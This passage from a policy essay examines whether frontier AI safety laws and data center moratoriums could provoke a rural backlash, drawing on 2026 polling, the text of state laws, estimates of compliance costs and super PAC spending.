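Opposition to data centers isn't universal, and broad restrictions can hurt places that want a project. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, LD 307, in 2026, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState. Mills supported a pause in principle but objected that the bill didn't exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that had lost its main employer and wanted the project to replace it. A University of Massachusetts-Lowell poll found that 72% of Maine voters opposed data center construction, Pluribus News reports. Mills's successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a statewide pause, so a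 moratorium could come up again.

If the moratorium had become law, Jay would have lost a specific investment because of a decision made in the state capital, largely to protect other towns. Residents would have known which law and which politicians to blame. This would be a backlash against AI governance in the strict sense, with a struggling place that felt ignored demanding fewer rules. A town's own moratorium is less likely to cause one because the residents who lose the investment can also vote to end the moratorium.

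On December 1, 2026, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center already under construction there (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Opponents had collected 425 signatures to put each of the two bond measures on the ballot. The vote was on the financing, not on whether to build (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), but it gave residents a chance to make the project harder, and those who wanted to do so lost.

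Landowners can also object to restrictions. Tyler Vincent, a commissioner quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune, defended a project by saying that "everybody has property rights". If a moratorium stops a farmer from selling land to a developer, the farmer loses far more than most of the neighbors gain.

The Netherlands has restricted data centers without banning them everywhere. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a farming town east of Amsterdam, approved a huge data center for Meta. Three months later a local party that opposed it came first in the municipal election, and Meta dropped the plan that summer. Dutch opposition also had many causes. A 2024 study by Rone, which Koyama and colleagues cite, found nine main concerns in 111 Dutch regional newspaper articles and in interviews with politicians and activists.

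In 2022, the Dutch government halted new hyperscale data centers for nine months, then confined them to two northern areas that already had some. A moratorium in Maine could have made a similar exception for the town of Jay.

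## Do rural people oppose rules on AI safety?

The November votes on data centers can't show what the same people think about audits of frontier models. Two opposite predictions about their views are plausible.

One prediction is that resentment will lead people who miss out on AI to distrust everything connected with it, including the officials who write its rules. The groups Cramer studied in rural Wisconsin reasoned somewhat like this, moving from complaints about distant decision makers to wanting less government. If resentment works the same way with AI, rural people should support safety rules less than city people do.

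If people judge a rule by what they personally would lose from it, rural Americans should accept limits on AI at least as readily as people in cities, because they use it about half as much. Owners of banned cars in Milan turned to Lega after losing something valuable, but someone who never opens a chatbot loses nothing obvious if a law delays the next version by six months.

Both predictions are consistent with rural people disliking AI, so evidence of that dislike can't show which one is right. Testing them requires comparing rural and urban support for the same rule.

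### What rural Americans think of AI

Rural Americans are less optimistic about AI than urban Americans. In 2025 EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found that 15% of rural Americans thought AI would do more to help society than to hurt it, compared with 25% of urban Americans. The gap was about the same for the economy (16% against 26%) and slightly wider for people's own lives (15% against 27%).

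Rural Americans also trust AI less. In the survey behind Microsoft's 2026 report, more than half of urban respondents but less than 40% of rural respondents said AI was likely to act in the public interest, according to Axios. In an older poll of rural Nebraskans, only 27% had used AI tools and most weren't confident that people were using AI in the public's best interest (Vogt, 2024, *Rural Poll shows many unfamiliar with and distrustful of AI*).

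Jobs are another worry. Marist Poll (2025) found in July that 75% of rural adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 58% of adults in big cities. Only 18% of the rural group used AI often, against 61% in big cities. The rural group contained only about 200 people, but the 17-point gap on jobs is too large to be just sampling error.

It's less clear that rural people are more afraid of AI in general. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,067 likely voters, found that 67% of rural voters were at least somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 71% in cities and 75% in suburbs. But 48% of rural voters expected people to use AI more to control individuals than to empower them, compared with 41% of urban and suburban voters. In December 2025 Fox News reported that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen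 by ten points in two years among both rural and suburban voters.

Rural people seem to worry more about data centers than urban and suburban Americans do. In a survey described by Cross, a reporter whose work appears on NPR Illinois, they were more concerned, especially about electricity costs and farmland.

### Most Americans say they want rules

Support for AI rules is high in almost every national poll. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Trust in AI was lower among people who wanted to keep the rules (30%) than among those who preferred speed (56%). Distrust of AI therefore goes together with support for rules, which fits the self-interest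 prediction better than the idea that people who distrust AI also reject its regulation.

The results were similar a year later. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Support was lower in a February Vanderbilt University poll, in which 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*).

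The questions closest to actual AI safety rules come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute described mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, meant to stop AI from helping to create biological weapons or escaping human control. It then made people choose between that policy and an alternative:

- 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation.
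- 66% chose the standards and 21% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's.
- When the standards weren't an option, 63% chose a temporary ban and 17% chose no rules.

The institute has a stake in these results. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) says that the institute educates the public about the urgent need for AI oversight and that its sister organization, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for AI legislation. The poll's wording may also have raised support for regulation, because the "no regulation" option placed all the responsibility on users, which few people would find attractive. But Gallup and Fox News, which don't campaign for AI laws, also found support of about 80%.

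The institute also asked whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI rules. Only 16% of voters said it should. Half wanted states to act until Congress does, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

### Few pollsters report support by place

Pollsters have published very few figures on whether rural people support AI rules less than urban people do. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) has 82 pages of tables that divide voters by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age, but not by where they live. Vigers and Lall give Gallup's results by party, and Balara gives those of Fox News by party and age. Marist Poll divided people by place, but asked about using AI and about jobs, not rules.

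Rasmussen Reports is an exception. It ran its survey with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and asked voters about a state or federal law that would make companies design AI to protect constitutional rights, such as freedom of speech and religion:

| Answer | Urban (331 people) | Suburban (523) | Rural (213) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 48% | 51% | 41% |
| Somewhat support | 30% | 27% | 34% |
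| Somewhat or strongly oppose | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 11% | 12% | 12% |

Total support was 75% among rural voters and 78% in each of the other groups. The three-point gap is well within sampling error for groups of this size, and true rural support could be anywhere from about ten points below urban support to about four points above it. Rural voters were less likely to support the law strongly, so they may be a little less committed to it.

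This is evidence against a large rural revolt over AI rules, but it has several weaknesses. The law was about constitutional rights, not catastrophic risk, and people who dislike regulation in general may still like a law that protects free speech. The question also began by telling people that AI raised "serious concerns". The rural voters in the sample were unusually moderate, favoring Trump over Harris by 48% to 38%, while Trump won the actual rural vote by a much wider margin. The sample may therefore have missed some strongly Republican opponents of regulation, although Republicans in this survey supported the law slightly more than Democrats did (80% to 77%).

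The same rural voters also weren't opposed to government action in general. In the poll, 66% of them favored taxing big technology companies to pay every American a basic income if AI destroyed millions of jobs, compared with 67% of voters in cities and 56% in suburbs. Cramer's Wisconsin groups, who thought government money always went to someone else, might have been more skeptical.

### Why party can't stand in for place

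Although rural areas lean Republican, rural and other Americans could differ widely on AI safety rules even if the two parties differ little. Only about 14% of Americans live in rural counties. If two-thirds of them vote Republican, they make up roughly a fifth of the party's voters. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Republicans wanted to keep AI safety rules. Even if only 60% of rural Republicans agreed, the party's average would still be 79% as long as about 84% of other Republicans did.

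A survey in Iowa allows a rough comparison of urban and rural views. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 500 people in each of the state's four congressional districts. The 3rd district contains Des Moines, the largest city, and the 4th covers much of the rural west and north. The table compares these two districts with the whole country.

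| Proposal | 3rd district | 4th district | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make new AI programs pass a government test | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| Let the government audit AI programs already in use | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| Work toward a treaty regulating large-scale AI | 77% | 79% | 77% |

The differences between the two districts are all within the margin of error, which is about six points for each district. The comparison probably understates any urban-rural gap, because the 3rd district includes farm counties and the 4th includes Ames, a college town where many people use AI. The testing and audit proposals were about AI that makes decisions on things like loans and hiring, so only the treaty and the agency come close to AI safety rules. Still, if rural Iowans strongly opposed regulating AI, support in the 4th district would probably be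 visibly lower.

### Do people who don't use AI want more rules?

Another way to test the predictions is to compare people by how much they use AI instead of where they live. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,320 adults how much the government had done to regulate AI:

| Group | Too little | About the right amount | Too much |
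|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light users | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Non-users were the most likely to say there was too little regulation, as the self-interest prediction implies, but also the most likely to say there was too much, as the resentment prediction implies. The center's survey a few months earlier had similar results, except that light users were slightly more likely than non-users to want more regulation. A minority of people who avoid AI may want less regulation of it, perhaps because they distrust government in general.

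The differences are too small to create a big divide between places. Marist Poll found a 43-point gap in frequent use between big cities and rural areas, and another poll found that heavy users were about seven points less likely than other people to say there was too little regulation. If only use mattered, rural people would be about three points more likely than people in big cities to want more regulation. This estimate is rough because the two polls defined heavy or frequent use differently.

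Evidence from other countries doesn't clearly favor either prediction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked 14,239 people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement rose with age, education, income, knowledge of AI and a belief that AI is risky. Rural Americans tend to be older and more skeptical of AI, which would raise their support, but also poorer and less likely to have a degree, which would lower it. The study didn't test the effect of rural or urban residence, so these effects could cancel out or leave rural support higher or lower than urban support.

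One of the study's findings does count against the resentment prediction. People who distrusted their government were no less likely to want AI regulation than people who trusted it. If anger at distant officials were turning people against AI rules, distrustful people should have been less likely to want them. But the result is an average across seven very different countries, so it could hide such an effect in rural America.

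Local officials might reflect rural opinion better, since many represent small towns and townships. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 of them in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% after ChatGPT's release, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The study compared officials by party, gender and education, but did not compare rural officials with urban ones. The survey is also old. At the time, 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, but by 2026 hundreds of local governments were restricting data centers.

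### How firm is the support?

Broad support for AI rules may not last through a political fight, partly because few people treat AI as a priority. In a May 2026 voter poll by the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% chose AI from a list as the most important issue, while 33% chose the cost of living. But *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs. The two results are compatible because people can call an issue important without ranking it above others.

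The size of the majority also depends on how pollsters ask. In March 2026, YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) found that 79% of people wanted more regulation of AI, and that AI ranked first among 45 industries that people wanted the government to regulate much more. That summer, 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that there was too little regulation. In a June poll for The Center Square, a news service, only 45% of registered voters said the same, according to Columbia Gorge News (2026). About a fifth of those voters gave no opinion, which explains part of the gap, but even among the rest the figure was only about 56%.

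The AI Policy Institute found the same sensitivity in its own survey, where support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Support for banning a local data center was 57% when the alternative was a data center without any AI rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. Some opponents of data centers may therefore accept one in exchange for rules, though they might react differently to an actual data center nearby.

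Support falls further when pollsters mention a serious drawback. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. 43% said limited regulation was riskier, 33% said strict rules were, and 23% weren't sure. But in a Change Research poll a month later, a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States lost its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say limited regulation was riskier in the first poll (48% against 42%), but less likely to favor stricter rules in the second. Opinions that change this much with the wording are probably not settled.

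Rural residents' support for "regulation" may not extend to the details of a particular law. Gallup didn't ask which rules its respondents wanted to keep, and the proposals in the seven-country study were hypothetical. People also know little about the rules that exist. In the Nebraska poll, 53% of rural residents said they were slightly informed about AI or not informed at all, so probably few of them could name a law such as the RAISE Act.

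People can also support regulation without trusting the regulator. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while only 48% wanted the government to do it. If rural resentment does affect AI rules, it may appear as distrust of the people enforcing rules that most rural people support.

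Support for a carbon tax can fall sharply once people see the price. About half of the French accepted an unspecified increase in the tax, but only 10% approved of Douenne and Fabre's plan, which stated the cost. The yellow vest protests probably account for part of that gap.

Gallup, Napolitan News Service and Change Research named slower development and a lost lead over China as downsides of AI safety rules. Those would affect the country, but most people wouldn't notice them in their own budgets. A question closer to the French survey's would name a cost to each household. But laws such as SB 53 put their duties on a few large companies, so it isn't obvious what household cost a pollster could truthfully name.

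## Could AI safety rules provoke a revolt of the same kind?

A household's share of the cost of AI safety laws is hard to identify, partly because it is so small. Fuel taxes, car bans and wind turbines place large or visible burdens on ordinary people, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't.

### What the three laws require

All three laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. SB 53 includes a finding that the state should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

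The laws are about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

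A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting serious incidents. The table draws on the text of SB 53, the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

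| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit every year | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

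Large developers in Illinois must also pay part of the state's cost of running the program. None of the laws lets officials decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What a user would pay

The cost of complying is uncertain. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read a June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart opposed the bill, and the draft was stricter than the final law, so these figures probably don't understate the paperwork by much. They may leave out most of the cost of testing models and keeping them secure, though the big developers already do some of both.

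*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites market rates of up to $395 an hour for software engineers. At that rate, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million. The table divides this cost, and two much higher invented ones, among a developer's users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week.

| Developer | Assumed yearly cost | Users | Cost per user per year |
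|---|---|---|---|
| The size of OpenAI, with Rinehart's highest estimate | $1.1 million | 1 billion | 0.1 cents |
| The size of OpenAI, with extra testing, audits and security | $100 million | 1 billion | 10 cents |
| Just above the revenue threshold | $10 million | 5 million | $2 |

Owners of banned cars in Milan reported a median loss of €3,750. A safety law would have to cost the developer €3.75 trillion to cost each of a billion users that much. Even if the $100 million figure is ten times too low, each user would pay a dollar a year, assuming the company passed on the whole cost. Rural people would pay less on average because a smaller share of them use AI.

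A company could print a "safety fee" on its bills to make customers notice the cost, but 10 cents a year would probably not anger many people. It could also pull its products out of Illinois, which would be easy for users there to notice and blame on the law. But filing the paperwork would almost certainly be cheaper than losing the state's customers.

The average cost per user leaves out what people could lose if a law delayed a model they needed or led a company to withhold it. For them, the loss could be far more than 10 cents. Current laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, so they give developers little reason to delay a model.

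The benefits of these laws are also hard to see, because nobody can point to a disaster that an incident report prevented. SB 53 has some advocates and perhaps a few companies to defend it, compared with the millions of pensioners who defend Social Security. Few voters might notice if an organized opponent tried to repeal SB 53, so these laws are more exposed to quiet repeal than to a popular revolt.

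Safety rules could still cause grievances that have little to do with the cost of compliance. They could limit who may use the strongest models, cancel projects that some places want, or look like the work of companies and distant officials. Fights over land could also draw attention away from the models.

### Limits on who may use the strongest models

The three laws don't restrict who may use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers' own safety frameworks and the thresholds in European law also focus on what developers must do, and barely address who may obtain a powerful model. It proposes sorting users into tiers, using the capability tests that companies already run.

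Companies have started to limit access themselves. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos 5.2, organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use that later version.

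Requiring organizations to apply for access to advanced AI models could favor cities, where many large hospitals, universities and security companies are. Suppose a city bank gets a model that finds security flaws in its computer systems, while a small town's water utility has nobody to fill in the application. Daniel Didech, the Illinois legislator who sponsored SB 315 in the House, said at the signing that attackers had already used AI against a municipal water and drainage utility. The town's utility would then face AI-assisted attacks without the best tools to defend against them.

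This would cause a backlash only if the restricted models could do something valuable that ordinary ones can't. That is plausible in cybersecurity but less so in everyday work. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, describes a study in which customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, and the least experienced resolved 34% more. Those gains didn't require a restricted model, so limits on the strongest models wouldn't take them away.

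People would also have to know that they were missing out and blame a rule for it. At present they would have to blame Anthropic, which chose the limits. A law that required users to have a license would give them an official to blame, and opponents of such a law could campaign on the essay's argument that AI should be in as many hands as possible. But so far there is little sign of public anger over restricted models, in rural areas or elsewhere.

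### Pauses that cancel projects

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data center construction until Congress regulates AI is the proposal most likely to impose large losses on particular places. The halt would end only when a new law "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress couldn't agree on that law, the halt would continue indefinitely.

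The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt data center construction until certain safeguards are in place, including that AI be "safe and effective" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A town that wanted a data center could therefore lose it because Congress hadn't settled how to regulate frontier models.

Losing a data center project could cost local people thousands of times more than anything in the table of compliance costs. In the hypothetical county of 20,000 people, a data center that paid its full property tax left the average household more than $1,000 a year better off. Workers and landowners could lose much more. They would know which law was responsible, and the bill's sponsors are famous.

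A revolt would require the bill to pass without an exemption for places that want a project, which looks unlikely for now. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The veto in Maine on behalf of Jay also showed that a small place can sometimes stop a restriction before it becomes law.

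Many rural politicians might also support a pause. In March 2026, legislators in more than 11 states, including Republican-run Oklahoma and South Dakota, were debating moratoriums, according to an earlier City Journal article.

The towns that wanted data centers might prevail even if they were outnumbered, since Ontario's turbine opponents were a minority too. But those opponents felt they were losing something they already had, while a town waiting for a data center would be losing something it had hoped for. So a pause would probably cause the most anger where construction had already begun.

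### Rules that companies helped to shape

Someone who distrusts both government and big technology companies could find plenty to dislike in how these laws were made. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust some of the rules.

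New York's law also became milder. The draft that Rinehart criticized set fines at 5% of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, and it covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. For the cheapest covered model, the fines would have been $5 million and $15 million. The final law caps them at $1 million and $3 million, which is 80% lower, and the reduction is larger for more expensive models.

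Developers also write the safety plans that the laws hold them to. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape SB 315. He told Dougherty that a company could follow its plan exactly, pass its audit and still release something risky. In California, the public can't request individual incident reports, and the state will publish only yearly summaries that don't identify the companies.

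Opponents of the rules could also object on geographic grounds. According to Dougherty, Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois contain about 20% of Americans but about 40% of the country's AI market, and say the three states' laws together set a national standard in practice. People in Kansas didn't elect any of the legislators who wrote those laws. The rural Wisconsin residents in Cramer's study resented decisions made in Madison and Milwaukee, and they might resent rules from Sacramento even more.

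SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from making their own rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 315 does something similar in Illinois. West Virginia used the same legal device to take away local control over data centers. Towns use their zoning powers all the time, but few would try to regulate how a company tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, so losing the power to do so is much less likely to anger anyone.

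Suspicion that companies wrote the rules could lead to a revolt only if people heard about the laws and decided that company influence was a reason to repeal them rather than make them stricter. The evidence so far suggests that they would choose stricter rules. Illinois required the audits that California had dropped, and Wisor sees those audits as only a step toward more outside scrutiny. The suspicion could make the rules seem less legitimate without reducing public support for regulation.

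The suspicion is also only partly fair. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits because auditors had no national standards to apply, and some of the industry's biggest donors tried to defeat the author of the RAISE Act.

### Siting fights and attention to the models

Rules on data centers could harm AI safety even if no one revolts against safety rules. Legislators have limited time, and voting for a moratorium on data centers lets them show angry constituents that they have done something about AI.

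Events in Congress are consistent with this worry. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues that moratoriums respond to political pressure without solving the underlying problems. The institute, a British think tank that wants governments to embrace AI, prefers investment in testing and auditing AI systems.

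This would count as crowding out only if legislators would otherwise have passed safety rules. Congress hadn't passed any before the fight over data centers intensified, so that fight can't be the whole reason for its inaction. The states offer a better test because they have acted on both issues. New York finished amending the RAISE Act in March 2026, and its legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium in June. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, during the busiest year yet for local data center restrictions. The two kinds of rule don't seem to have competed much in either state.

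### The fight over preemption

The most serious attempts to remove AI rules have come from the federal government. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could weaken state laws without any state repealing its own.

The House proposed stopping enforcement of state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to take the proposal out of a budget bill. The margin overstates how much senators agreed, because some supporters of the proposal gave up before the vote. By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump issued an executive order against burdensome state AI laws.

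The data center revolt then seems to have changed what the White House asked for. Its legislative framework of March 2026 still sought federal control of much AI regulation but would have left zoning to state and local governments. It acknowledged that some Americans worried about their children and their electricity bills. City Journal saw this as a concession to local anger and argued that the administration had lost the fight to set national AI policy, at least for now. Local opponents of data centers may therefore have narrowed the federal plan, but the exemption protected their power over land and did not extend to state safety laws.

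In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bill would also make some existing federal AI programs permanent. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

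Supporters of preemption argue mainly that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. That argument concerns the national economy and gives people in small towns no particular reason to be angry about the rules. Preemption could itself provoke resentment, since it would move decisions from state capitals to Washington.

President Trump's statements on AI have varied. On September 14, 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He could lead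 a campaign against binding safety laws, but he hasn't presented them as harmful to rural America.

Trump would also struggle to unite his party behind such a campaign. According to the later City Journal essay, some people on the right see AI as a source of growth and opportunity, while others fear for children's safety and dislike the power of big technology companies. The essay cites a study by the polling firm Echelon Insights that sorted Americans into seven groups by their views of 13 industries. The two groups most favorable to AI made up only 30% of voters. One was mainly Republican and optimistic about innovation, and the other consisted of young, mostly male enthusiasts for new technology.

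### Who paid for campaigns in 2026

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate that spending with a candidate. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president and some of its investors, started in August 2025. Public First started a few months later to counter it and says it supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

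The networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores was running for Congress in New York City and lost the Democratic primary in June. The spending against him was the most direct attempt to punish a politician for an AI safety law, and it may have worked. But he lost in one of the most urban districts in the country, after a campaign funded by wealthy donors, so the result isn't evidence of a rural or populist revolt. It also doesn't show that voters disliked the law, because they had many other reasons to prefer another Democrat.

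After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million on hand. Rick Claypool, of the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

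*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though it would want people to see them that way. Democrats did well across the country, so many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway.

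A broader count looks just as bad for the industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. This count is less informative about AI, however, because cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million total, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

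Leading the Future had $34 million to spend and mostly supported candidates in safe seats. If many voters wanted to repeal AI rules, the group would have had good reason to campaign on repeal in close races. It may have been buying goodwill from candidates who were going to win, as White says cryptocurrency groups do. Either way, its choice of races doesn't suggest that repeal was popular.

### Rural interests in the case against rules

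Campaigners invoke small towns mostly in arguments about land. Maine's governor spoke up for Jay, and a Utah commissioner defended a data center on property-rights grounds. The March City Journal article urged Trump to hold more campaign stops promoting data center construction jobs and asked AI companies to spread their wealth to "rural communities that already feel left behind". It aimed to win support for building AI and didn't blame safety rules for holding those communities back.

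George Borrello, a Republican state senator from the largely rural southwest of New York, came closer to opposing a rule on AI itself. According to The Post-Journal's *Legislature Passes AI Reporting Requirement* (2026), he called a bill "very onerous" because it would fine companies $500 a day for failing to report how AI was affecting their hiring. The bill covers large and publicly traded companies in any industry. Borrello argued that employers can't easily tell whether AI caused a hiring decision, an objection unrelated to rural areas or catastrophic risk. Still, it suggests that a rural politician might find a rule like this more worth attacking than one on frontier models, since a local factory could have to report on its hiring but will never train a frontier model.

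The vote on SB 315 is better evidence of how rural politicians treat safety laws. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, with support from members from farm districts, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. If rural voters had been angry about the bill, or their representatives had thought they could stir up anger, at least one House member would probably have voted no.

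That could change if opponents found a more persuasive argument. A campaign could claim, for example, that safety laws are keeping a medical tool from rural clinics. It could say this even if the laws affected no such tool, just as opponents of the Affordable Care Act used invented threats as well as real losses.

### Could public anger strengthen the case for rules?

Many politicians argue that anger about AI is a reason to regulate it more. Ocasio-Cortez blames the harm that data centers do to communities on "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI". When Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, he warned that without guardrails a few companies would avoid accountability and "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people".

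Some of their opponents agree about the effect, though they regret it. The later City Journal essay warns that a hostile public leads to moratoriums, punitive taxes and licensing. The Tony Blair Institute compares AI with nuclear power, which stagnated for decades partly because of accidents such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the political reaction to them. Public fear of nuclear power led governments to restrict it, rather than leading people to demand looser safety rules.

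The midterms give this argument some support. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight. But they note that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the new majority may not feel it has a mandate to regulate AI.

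Anger may also produce rules that have little to do with what frontier models can do. A county's ban on data centers doesn't make any model safer, because the developer can train it somewhere else. The Sanders bill tries to solve this by allowing construction to resume only after safety legislation passes, but it would also stop projects in towns that want them. The strategy most likely to turn anger into safety rules could therefore create the first large group of people with a reason to oppose those rules.

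### The weakest link for each kind of rule

For the burden that each kind of rule creates, the table shows which link in the five-link chain from grievance to repeal is least likely to hold.

| Kind of rule | Who would bear the burden | Weakest link | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | A few large developers | Burdens fall unevenly across places | Users would pay cents a year wherever they live |
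| Limits on who may use the strongest models | Small organizations that can't get access | People notice and resent it | Ordinary models stay available, and few rural people use AI heavily |
| National pause on data center construction | Towns, workers and landowners that want a project | Blame turns into repeal | Voters in most places want limits, so few politicians would gain |
| Local limits on data centers | Landowners, and residents who want the tax revenue | People blame the rule | Most residents are angry at the project and want the rule |
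| State preemption of local control over data centers | Residents who lose a say | Blame turns into repeal | Tucker County's supporters lacked the votes to change HB 2014 |

The rating for safety frameworks and audits is the most certain, because the cost per user would stay small even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of 100. The rating for access limits is the least certain, because no state has yet passed a law that would test it.

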